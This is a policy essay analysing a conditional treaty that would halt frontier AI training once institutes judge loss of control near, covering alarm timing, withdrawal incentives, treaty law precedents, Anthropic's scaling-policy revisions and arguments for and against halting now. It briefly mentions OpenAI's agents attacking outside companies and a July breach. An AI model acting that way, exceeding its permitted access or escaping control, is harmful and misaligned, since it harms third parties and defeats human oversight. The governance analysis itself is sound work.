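An automatic interim pause saves the most time. Under the rule that lets any two of five institutes impose a short pause, task length grows by only about 7% before the pause if the first sign reaches the institutes within a day, repeating the test takes a week, voting takes two days, and the company stops a day later. The slower steps then happen while the suspect training is paused.

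The training time lost to false alarms depends on how long the institutes take to check them. In the earlier example, two of the five institutes raise a false alarm in about 8% of assessments. If they assess the frontier once a month, developers would train for about a year on average between false alarms. With a three-week pause each time, training would be paused about 5% of the time. If confirmation took twelve weeks, as METR's study did, and the pause lasted until it was complete, that would rise to about 18%. Ending the pause after three weeks regardless would keep the figure at about 5%, but training would restart nine weeks before the examiners had an answer.

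#### Sounding the alarm earlier

Drafters could widen the safety margin without a new procedure. They would estimate the dangerous level and how long the process would take, then set the trigger at 31% of that level, or at 13% if they expected the process to follow the slow path.

But the margin depends on a forecast of growth. If growth returned to METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, models at 31% of the dangerous level would be nearly twelve months away from it, so a process that took six months would stop training about six months too early. If growth were instead twice as fast as forecast, the same margin would cover only three months, and training would stop after the models had passed the dangerous level. A margin also does not protect against dangers that appear suddenly, for instance when someone gives a finished model better tools.

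Stopping early also means acting on weaker evidence, which hurts governments politically. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official in June blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities. About two weeks later, Combs (2026) described mounting criticism in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*. Those restrictions affected the customers of only two companies, but institutes that halted every frontier developer over a capability still six months from dangerous would face far more criticism, with nothing visible to cite in their defense.

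The three remedies work better together, with the weakest evidence triggering only the lightest measure. A first sign could slow one developer's research, two institutes could pause its training within days, and only a confirmed finding would stop every developer. The wide margin would then have to cover only the general halt. Of all the steps, confirmation is probably the best one to spend money on beforehand, because shortening it from twelve weeks to three would bring a general halt forward by nine weeks and cut the idle time from false alarms by more than two thirds.

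## Keeping states in: withdrawal, breach and an agreed end to the halt

Once training has stopped, each government has to keep choosing not to restart it. A government could restart in secret, or leave the treaty openly and perhaps legally. Most arms control treaties let a member withdraw after a few months' notice, so a government that gave three months' notice on the day of the alarm would be free to train again when the notice expired.

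### Why the temptation peaks at the alarm

While the treaty is dormant, a state has little to gain by breaking it. Suppose each of two states earns 10 units a year from training frontier models and spends 1 unit on registers, reports and drills. A state that skipped these would save 1 unit, and its rival would hardly be worse off.

After the alarm, much more is at stake. Assume that each state now chooses once between halting and training, and that:

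- a state that trains alone gains 30 from its lead,
- a state that halts alone loses 60 by falling behind,
- if both train, each gains 10,
- loss of control would cost each state 1,000, and each state that trains adds equally to its probability.

The table gives the results for one of the two states, counting a halt by both as zero.

| Risk added by each state that trains | Both halt | It trains, rival halts | It halts, rival trains | Both train |
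|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 10 | −80 | −30 |
| 5% | 0 | −20 | −110 | −90 |
| 10% | 0 | −70 | −160 | −190 |

At 2%, a state does better by training, whatever its rival does. Both therefore train, and each ends up 30 units worse off than if both had halted, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At 5%, each does best by copying the other, so a halt can last if both expect it to. At 10%, a state would halt even if its rival kept training. The institutes' finding could therefore help keep states in the treaty just by raising a sceptical government's estimate from 2% to 5%.

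A state that puts the added risk at 5% should halt only if it thinks the chance of its rival training in secret is below 50%. If it puts the added risk at 4%, that limit drops to 25%, so good inspections matter most to governments that are only moderately worried.

The temptation to break the halt also grows as models improve. A model capable enough to set off the alarm would probably be the most useful one yet built. If a lead were worth 60 units instead of 30, a state that put the risk at 5% would gain 10 by training while the other halted, and both would again face the prisoner's dilemma.

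These numbers are invented, and real states would not be in equal positions. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so an American government would have some time to discover cheating before it lost its lead. A Chinese government that halted while American companies secretly continued would start behind and fall further back every month.

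### What the law allows

Most arms control treaties use the same withdrawal clause. A member may leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events and give notice, which is three months in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and six in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. If an AI treaty copied this clause, any party could cite the finding that loss of control was near as the extraordinary event that justified leaving.

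A government that saw an alarm coming could give notice of withdrawal at the first worrying test result, while the institutes were still checking it. The table shows how long that country's training would then stay halted, using the earlier estimates of 19 days and nearly 11 months from first sign to halt. It includes the notice period that Finke (2026) recommends in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* for a treaty that caps training compute.

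| Notice period | Where it comes from | Length of halt if the process is fast | Length of halt if the process is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 10 weeks | None |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | 15 weeks | None |
| 6 months | Intermediate-range missiles, landmine ban | 23 weeks | None |
| 1 year | Kyoto Protocol, Paris Agreement | 49 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2 years | Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | Nearly 2 years | Just over 1 year |

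A treaty with no withdrawal clause is harder to leave. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) lets a member withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave, and the member must give a year's notice. In 1997 North Korea announced that it was leaving the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN replied that North Korea could not leave unless every other party agreed. North Korea later resumed reporting to the treaty's committee, though the treaty has hardly restrained how the government treats its people.

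#### Breach by another party

A state may also stop performing a treaty because another party has broken it. The Vienna Convention defines a material breach as repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Secret frontier training during a halt would clearly qualify. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may then suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, the other members can suspend or end it if they all agree, and any one of them may suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every member's position. One big secret training run would probably do that, so a single violation could allow every other member to suspend its duties.

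A state that relies on this rule normally has to notify the others and give them three months to object. The Convention makes an exception for special urgency, which a government would surely claim if it thought a rival was about to overtake it.

The missile treaty ended in much this way. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing a forbidden cruise missile, and Russia denied it. In February 2019 the US government gave six months' notice of withdrawal and, citing the breach, suspended its obligations immediately. Russia then suspended its own. The notice period ran out on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. The accusation of a breach had removed most of the value of the six months' warning that the parties had promised each other.

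#### Changed circumstances

Leaving on the ground that circumstances have changed is much harder. The parties must not have foreseen the change, it must have destroyed an essential basis of their consent, and it must radically transform what they still have to do. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected this ground when it refused to release Hungary from a dam project on the Danube, even though communism had collapsed since Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to the project.

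The alarm could hardly count as unforeseen, because the parties would have written the treaty to deal with it. Finke thinks a more likely case is a country outside the treaty getting a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

### States that left when the cost came due

The Kyoto Protocol required Canada to cut its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 6% below their 1990 level. In 2009 its emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level. In December 2011 the environment minister announced that Canada would withdraw, and estimated that it would otherwise have to spend about 14 billion Canadian dollars on foreign emission credits. The minister also complained that the protocol did not limit the two largest emitters, the United States and China. The withdrawal took effect after a year's notice, sixteen days before the target period ended.

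North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer match for an AI halt, because it began when inspectors asked for more access. On 12 March 1993 the government announced that it would leave. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2011), it cited American and South Korean military exercises and a demand by the International Atomic Energy Agency for special inspections. It suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the notice ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that only the one remaining day of notice applied. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Many members still don't accept that the withdrawal was valid, but their objection has had no visible effect on the weapons programme.

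That remaining day points to a loophole that drafters of an AI treaty could close in a sentence. A government that suspends its withdrawal notice and later decides to leave should have to start the notice period again, so that it can't keep a nearly expired notice in reserve.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all democracies facing a real threat from neighbouring Russia, gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they would withdraw from the landmine ban. In effect, they had treated the ban as a promise for peacetime. They had joined when a land war with Russia seemed remote, but Russia, which never joined, had since invaded Ukraine.

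The landmine treaty also contains something close to a ban on withdrawal after the trigger. If a state is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out, it stays bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. Several members objected that the treaty does not allow this. They had no practical way to make Ukraine comply, and many of them were supplying it with weapons.

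Most members have stayed in all three treaties. North Korea is the only one of about 190 states to have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Canada was the only country to leave Kyoto, and more than 150 states remain in the landmine ban. That is encouraging, but staying was no great burden for most of those states. An AI halt would place nearly all of its burden on two countries at the same time, and both would be powerful enough to ignore objections if they withdrew.

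### What companies did with their own if-then promises

No state has yet been bound by a conditional duty to stop training, so company promises are the nearest evidence. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, and no outside body decides whether a model has crossed them.

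Several of the policies let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind described its protective measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones.

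A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to admit how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to regulate.

#### Anthropic's revision of 2026

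Apart from that footnote, Anthropic's promise to stop did not depend on what its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces the commitment to pause from the first version of the policy through version 2.2. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | When its models outgrow its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures |
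| 2.2, May 2025 | When a model in training is as capable as one that needs stronger security, and that security is not in place |
| 3.0, February 2026 | When it cannot yet show that a highly capable model is safe and it has a clear lead, or when it has yet to match rivals who all have strong safety measures |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, and it would consider pausing in other cases |

Anthropic's original text required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the 2025 version, Anthropic promised that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", a set of protections against theft of a model's weights by criminals and other non-state attackers.

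Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps an equally ambitious list of safeguards, but only as recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If Anthropic has a highly capable model and no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every relevant competitor has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as long as it needs to match them. The policy requires no delay in the most dangerous case, when several companies are similarly advanced and at least one lacks strong safety measures.

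Anthropic's main reason was the one that any state would give for leaving a treaty. If one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added three more reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available before such studies ended.
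- Governments had moved slowly, and politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might find the higher safeguards impossible. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was not currently achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, as Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a defender of the revised policy wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, and would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version if changing it later would count as a betrayal.

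That defence is reasonable for a company policy, since nobody writing in 2023 could know what good safeguards would look like in 2026. But it would ruin a treaty, because a state halts its own training in the belief that its rival will keep its promise to halt even if it later decides that halting is unwise.

Anthropic had met the first of its stricter standards in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. On 10 February 2026 it judged that its newest model could not yet do all the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that this was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The timing does not prove that the approaching threshold caused the change, but Anthropic wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. So the promise ended before anyone could see whether it would have stopped a training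 run.

Anthropic then revised the new trigger, its threshold for automated AI research, in April and again in July, according to the changelog in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the July wording, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. The company explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and had proved difficult to put into practice. By November, it was warning investors that it might soon meet the threshold. The changes may all be improvements, and Anthropic published them. But if treaty members could redefine the trigger as they approached it, they might never reach it. An AI treaty should therefore require alarms to be judged by the definitions in force when the first sign appeared.

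A treaty might hold better than Anthropic's policy did, because a state would need the other parties' consent to amend it, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its policy by itself. More importantly, a treaty that bound every frontier developer would remove Anthropic's main reason for backing out, though it would not make the ambiguous thresholds any clearer.

No rule required Anthropic's November delay to its next training run. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident, and that the company could extend it if it was dissatisfied with the model's safety and security. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in general releases, which is different from a delay in training. Anthropic's shares, which had been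 trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened. A short delay that a company chooses for itself can therefore cost it little or even please investors, but an open-ended halt on a date chosen by somebody else would be much harder to accept.

### Making it harder to leave

#### No withdrawal after the trigger

The treaty could suspend the right to withdraw as soon as the institutes make their finding. By itself, this would encourage governments to give notice before the finding as test results worsened, and every departure would make the others more nervous. The rule therefore also has to suspend notices that have been given but have not yet taken effect, as the landmine treaty does in wartime.

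Ukraine's suspension shows how little such a rule can do against a government that believes its survival is at stake. The rule's main effect is legal. A state that resumed training would be breaking the treaty instead of leaving it, so the others could impose penalties without arguing about whether it had a right to withdraw. The state's own courts and officials might also be more likely to resist the decision.

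A permanent ban on withdrawal would probably deter states from signing. A ban for the first twelve months of a halt seems more realistic, after which states could withdraw with ordinary notice.

#### Longer notice

A two-year notice period would outlast even the slow process by about a year, but it would also give the departing state time to prepare. Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty in December 1934 and designed the *Yamato* before the two years ended. A government leaving an AI treaty could spend its notice period buying chips, building data centers and improving its training methods, then start a much larger training run on the first day it was legal.

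Finke argues for a short notice period because a country outside the treaty might obtain enough chips to train at the members' limit and start building a frontier data center. The fastest construction of such a center so far took about four months, so Finke wants members to be free to respond within that time. Four months is shorter than the notice period in nearly three quarters of the 86 international agreements in a study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

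The two aims conflict only if the same notice period applies to every withdrawal. Drafters could allow withdrawal on four months' notice when inspectors confirm that an outsider is building a large training site, and require two years' notice in all other cases. A member could not then get the shorter period by vaguely citing its supreme interests.

#### Trade penalties

In the example above, a state that puts the added risk at 2% gains 10 units by training while its rival halts. A penalty of more than 10 units would make halting the better choice if it were sure to be imposed. If inspectors would catch the state only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 20. To deter the state from training when its rival was also training, the penalty would have to exceed 50, and the cheating rival could hardly impose it.

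Other countries might. Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment for advanced chip factories, and Taiwan produces most of the leading chips. A treaty could require these suppliers to stop all deliveries to a state that resumed training during a halt. Scher and colleagues also list sanctions and visa bans, and would let members disrupt a dangerous project if nothing else worked. (Disruption of a great power's data centers could start a war, so the threat is believable mainly against weaker states.)

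Supply bans work slowly, because a state that already had 100,000 powerful chips could finish a very large training run long before it needed replacements. Penalties also need domestic political support, and small countries that depend on American protection or Chinese trade may not want to enforce them. Finke assumes that the great powers would face only minor material pressure to comply, and would do so mainly to protect their reputations.

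#### Shared custody of chips

States could avoid relying on reputation by giving up sole control of their hardware. Finke describes a more favorable case in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any member can stop the work by withholding its key. Leaving would then be physically difficult as well as illegal. But a hostile government could also withhold its key to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute, as it could with jointly approved chip licences.

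Chips could also be kept in a third country. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, so it would have had to produce more before it could build a bomb. Chips suit this arrangement better than uranium because their owner can still use them over a network. If loss of control were judged to be near, the host country would cut the connection.

However, custody has to cover almost all of a state's chips. At the speeds Scher and colleagues estimate, a state with 100,000 H100 chips would need about 12 days for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If half of its chips were abroad, it would need 24 days. If 95% were abroad, it would need eight months, which is long enough for other states to react. No great power is likely to keep 95% of its best chips abroad, least of all those its armed forces use. Locks on chips at home are more plausible politically, but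 they have to withstand a government with years to study them.

### Agreeing in advance how the halt ends

A state's willingness to stay also depends on how long it expects the halt to last. Suppose a halt costs it 10 units of income a year, and leaving would bring penalties worth 30. Setting aside the danger itself, the state would stay for a two-year halt, which would cost it 20. If it expected the halt to last more than three years, or saw no end to it, leaving would cost less than staying, and it would lose least by leaving on the first day, before it had given up any income.

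This fear has some basis, because the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose might last for decades. It would end only after several conditions are met, including wide agreement that researchers know how to align superintelligent systems, and each could take a long time to meet.

Finke found that none of the major treaties in the survey specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly regulated withdrawal by a single member. For AI, Finke would specify relaxation conditions, which raise the permitted level of training in steps, and possibly a termination condition, which removes the limits permanently. Governments will probably change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, so they will want a plausible way out. Without one, they are more likely to break the treaty.

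Finke rated the main options as follows.

| What would loosen the limits | Does it track the real danger? | Can states verify it? | Does it leave states enough freedom? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Poorly | Easily | Moderately | Developers prepare to race on that date |
| No serious AI incidents | Moderately | Easily | Moderately | Calm under the limits says little about safety without them |
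| Progress in safety and preparedness | Well | Moderately | Moderately | Experts disagree about what progress would be enough |
| A joint global AI project | Moderately | Easily | Poorly | A state whose membership is required could block it |
| Consent of all members, with no stated condition | Moderately | Easily | Poorly | The halt may continue after the danger has passed |

These are one author's judgements, and some look too optimistic. States may find it hard to verify that there have been no incidents, given how long OpenAI took to understand its own in July. Anyone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

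Progress in safety would be the best measure, but no one can define it. Finke gives an example of a misleading test. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. States that relied on the first result would have loosened a treaty's limits for a system that was still easy to misuse.

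Because of such difficulties, Finke would set the limits first and choose the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The five-year date reassures states that fear an endless halt, but it also gives a member that wants the limits to end an incentive to reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. The reversed vote used in the Iran sanctions would create the opposite problem, since one state could keep the halt going forever. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of members approve the next step. This would reduce both problems if neither the United States nor China could block that step alone, but neither country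 is likely to agree to that condition.

Timing the relaxation of the compute limit is also awkward. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the low end of Barnett's range, then after five years a training run at the same limit would achieve as much as a run with 243 times the compute today. Keeping the limit fixed would therefore be a very large relaxation. To hold capability steady, a treaty would have to tighten its compute limit every year, even if governments had expected it to be relaxed gradually.

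Under a conditional treaty, the organisation could do its work before the duty to halt took effect, while developers were still training and disagreement cost no company money. Finke's plan lacks this advantage because it starts with the limits already in force. By the time of an alarm, members could have a list of the tests and safety arguments that would let training resume. Finke suggests that companies help by turning their existing minimum conditions for releasing a model into conditions sufficient for going ahead. Anthropic's experience with its thresholds suggests that the list would need regular revision. It would be safest to allow changes only before an alarm, or afterwards with the consent of states on both sides of the race.

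## Judging the conditional treaty against a halt now and against no treaty

Even a well-drafted conditional treaty would be the wrong choice if states ought to halt frontier training now, or if they ought to sign no treaty at all. Advocates of an immediate halt expect a conditional treaty to trigger too late. Opponents of regulation see little danger and expect a halt to do more harm than the AI it prevents. An example with invented numbers illustrates their disagreement.

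### Three choices and two probabilities

Suppose that continued training would lead to a disastrous loss of control with probability 0.2. Preventing the disaster adds 100 units of value, and a halt subtracts 15. If there is no danger, the institutes raise a false alarm with probability 0.1. Having no treaty has a value of zero.

A halt now costs 15 for certain and prevents the disaster if one was coming, so it is worth

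0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5.

Under a conditional treaty, states pay for a halt only after an alarm. Let *q* be the chance that, when the danger is real, the alarm comes and the halt works in time. The states then gain 100 − 15 = 85. When there is no danger, they lose 15 one time in ten. The treaty is therefore worth

0.2 × *q* × 85 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 15 = 17*q* − 1.2.

The conditional treaty is better than no treaty if *q* is above about 0.07, and better than a halt now if *q* is above about 0.36. Which option is best depends heavily on the probability of danger.

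| Probability that the danger is real | Value of a halt now | Value of a conditional treaty | The conditional treaty is best if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −14 | 0.85*q* − 1.49 | Never, since no treaty is better |
| 0.1 | −5 | 8.5*q* − 1.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 17*q* − 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 42.5*q* − 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 80.75*q* − 0.08 | 0.99 |

If *q* is 0.5, the conditional treaty is the best of the three options for anyone who puts the danger between about 3% and 24%. That range widens to between 2% and 61% if *q* is 0.9, and shrinks to between 8% and 17% if *q* is 0.2. People outside the range can reject the treaty without contradicting themselves, even if they agree with its supporters about how well it would work.

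Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, falls inside it. In *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), an episode of the London Futurists podcast, he cited the researcher Toby Ord's estimate of roughly a one in ten chance of an AI catastrophe within a hundred years, which he thought realistic. At that probability, a halt now loses 5 units, while a conditional treaty has a net benefit even if it fails most of the time. Someone who starts from 50% would prefer the conditional treaty to a halt now only if the treaty almost never failed.

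Any value for *q* is hard to defend because it depends on five steps. Tests have to detect the danger, the institutes have to declare it, governments have to order the halt, companies have to stop soon enough, and states have to stay in the treaty. If each step succeeds with probability 0.8, *q* is 0.33, slightly too low to beat a halt now in the main example. At 0.9 each, *q* is 0.59. The voting rule also has a large effect. If the American and Chinese institutes must both declare the danger, they catch 36% of real dangers on the earlier assumptions, so *q* could barely reach the break-even point even if every later step succeeded.

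### The case for stopping now

PauseAI (2024) would forbid training general-purpose systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless their safety can be guaranteed. It would also require an international agency to approve each large training run. ControlAI, a campaign group that Andrea Miotti directs, wants states to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for twenty years. MIRI, which has drafted a detailed treaty, also wants a halt now.

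#### Nobody knows where the edge is

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an early version of MIRI's treaty, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but can't see it, so it is sensible to brake. Scher adds that racing ahead of China might leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

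But an immediate halt also needs a threshold. PauseAI sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP, a trillion parameters, or capabilities that developers expect to exceed GPT-4's. MIRI's published draft sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither group claims to know at what point developers would lose control, but both want to stop early enough that the exact point hardly matters. A conditional treaty could do the same by setting its trigger very early, and with a wide enough margin it would become an immediate halt.

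Part of this dispute is about how close AI is to a dangerous level. In May 2025, Barten told the podcast's hosts that he would find it hard to pause AI even if he were a king with the power to do it, because AI was probably not at that level yet and there were large economic reasons to continue. If the length of the tasks that models can complete has doubled every 3.6 months since then, it has grown about 32-fold. Someone who agreed with his reasoning then could now want the same halt as PauseAI without having changed their mind about conditional treaties.

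PauseAI's proposal is also conditional, since training would stop first and resume only after proof of safety. This puts the burden of proof on developers from the first day, which makes sense if tests cannot rule out danger. But if researchers never learn how to make frontier systems safe, the halt would be permanent, and a cost of 15 units may then be much too low.

#### The alarm may come too late

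PauseAI warns against relying on model evaluations alone, and the July breach showed why. Barten answers that he hopes AI will improve gradually, so that experts and the public grow more cautious as models become visibly more capable and more dangerous. He concedes that the situation is quite dangerous if progress is very fast.

This fits awkwardly with the Observatory's own argument for signing early, which is that a sudden breakthrough could put human-level AI within a few months' training time. A breakthrough that quick might also leave the institutes no time to notice it. If progress is slow, states could wait for clearer evidence and negotiate then. A treaty already in force therefore helps most if the warning lasts longer than the halting process, which takes at least 19 days, but is shorter than the time states would need to make a new treaty. The well-known treaties compared earlier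 took a median of 20 months just to get from signature to entry into force. That window is fairly wide, but the warning may not fall inside it.

In the online discussion of the 2024 proposal, one reader asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there. Another complained that the article was presented as a solution but left the crucial details to the institutes. Barten changed the headline and replied that the Observatory had wanted to outline a solution, and that others would have to fill in a lot, including when to pause. His reply was candid, but it leaves *q* unknown. A reader who suspects that nobody will ever agree on when to pause has good reason to prefer a halt with a set date.

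#### A dormant treaty could license the race

Governments that signed a conditional treaty could let their companies keep training while telling voters they had dealt with the problem. The companies might even speed up, since a halt would lock in their ranking at the time.

The Existential Risk Observatory's 2025 treaty partly answers this, since it would require oversight of large models even before an alarm was raised. However, it would not slow a company whose models kept passing their safety tests, and companies are already free to race without a treaty.

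Speed is a harder problem for waiting for evidence. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises Amodei for wanting transparency laws first and binding rules later, while expecting "powerful AI" within one or two years. California passed its transparency law in September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT launched. If a fairly light law takes that long, a stricter one may well arrive too late. A conditional treaty avoids one delay, because legislators would pass the binding rule before anyone finds that loss of control is near. But states would still have to negotiate and ratify the treaty within the same one or two years.

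#### An immediate halt could fail too

The example favors a halt now because it assumes that the halt works. The MIRI plan would ban AI research as well as large training runs, because better methods would otherwise keep raising capability, but Scher acknowledges that checking a ban on research "looks pretty hard". The economic stakes are also larger than in most precedents. Scher puts the market for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned at about $10 billion, and guesses that AI is about thirty times bigger.

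If an immediate halt works only with probability *h*, it is worth 20*h* − 15 in the main example. Below *h* = 0.75, states would do better with no treaty. Many risks to a conditional treaty, such as secret data centers and governments that change their minds, also apply to an immediate halt. An immediate halt avoids only the failures of detection and timing.

An earlier halt does have a practical advantage, as Scher points out. If training stops before anyone has built a dangerous model, inspectors don't have to police the use of finished models as well. But the halt has to last longer, and it gets harder to maintain. PauseAI expects that training a superintelligent model might one day cost a few thousand dollars, and suggests limiting the publication of training methods and the power of consumer hardware. In the podcast, Barten mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of controlling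 such cheap technology through universal surveillance, but was sceptical of it. He would instead regulate chip factories and their suppliers, which are few and large. That might work for a decade or two, but it does little to control a model that runs on an old laptop.

Barten considers PauseAI's position intellectually defensible and supports its work, though he says its members are "not really on this wavelength". A campaigner might reasonably demand a halt now and accept a conditional treaty as second best. But governments could accept the treaty at once, and the campaign for a halt would then lose its audience.

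### The case for no treaty

#### The danger is speculative

Yann LeCun's comparison with worrying about turbojet safety in 1920 is mainly an argument about timing. Defenders of a conditional treaty can accept much of it, because they would ask for a halt only when something like the turbojet existed. But the comparison fails after that point, because engineers made jets safe partly by investigating crashes, and nobody would be able to investigate a permanent loss of control. The standards are also very different for failures that people survive. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, says in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that people do not tolerate airline crashes but "do tolerate significant AI failures".

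In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa sees no cause for concern. He argues that the growing share of Anthropic's code written by AI is a sign of a helpful tool rather than "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, thinks the big companies are jumping on a "hype train".

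Since they said this in June, OpenAI's agents have attacked outside companies, and METR has estimated that capability scores at Anthropic were rising almost twice as fast as before. These developments make it harder to call the technology merely helpful, though neither shows that people are about to lose control. Riedl's suspicion about motives may still be right, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it called for a possible pause. But a company can exaggerate a real danger, which is a reason to let public institutes examine the evidence.

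Giansiracusa also calls a slowdown "literally impossible", partly because he thinks Elon Musk would never take part. Musk has since publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down but has promised nothing, so Giansiracusa may still be right about him.

President Donald Trump was blunter. In a 14 September post quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of an AI takeover with warnings about climate change. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he claimed to be a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". Before the end of the month, he had agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers and had signed the voluntary accord with six companies, so his position was less fixed than his posts suggest.

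Barten argued in *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* that people who doubt AI will become so capable have "no rational reason" to refuse a conditional treaty, because in their view the condition will never arise. This slightly overstates the case. In the example, a government that puts the danger below about 1.7% loses by signing even if the treaty works perfectly, because it still expects false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% instead of 10%, that threshold would fall to about 0.2%. A drafter who wanted the sceptics' signatures would therefore do better to make false alarms rarer or less damaging than to keep arguing about extinction.

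A president who sees fear of losing control of AI as the problem might still refuse to sign. Signing would show investors and voters that the government took that risk seriously, and in September Trump was saying the opposite.

#### The companies can deal with it

David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies to slow down if they wanted to, since they were the frontier. But he said they should stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that would override product liability. Sacks thinks liability and market pressure already discipline them.

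Liability helps against ordinary harm, and states can have it alongside a treaty. The European Union will apply strict product liability to standalone software from 9 December. But no court can make a company pay for damage far greater than the company is worth, and courts may not exist after a permanent loss of control. Liability also gives a company little protection against rivals willing to take bigger risks. If two companies slowed down without an agreement, they would mostly be letting a third take the lead, and Sacks opposes relaxing the law that makes an agreement risky.

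Barten, a former engineer, would not leave the decision to developers. He said that people building a system give nearly all their attention to making it work, and that those with shares in the company are also biased. He thought academics were only somewhat better, because they want to be the first to publish.

#### China would win

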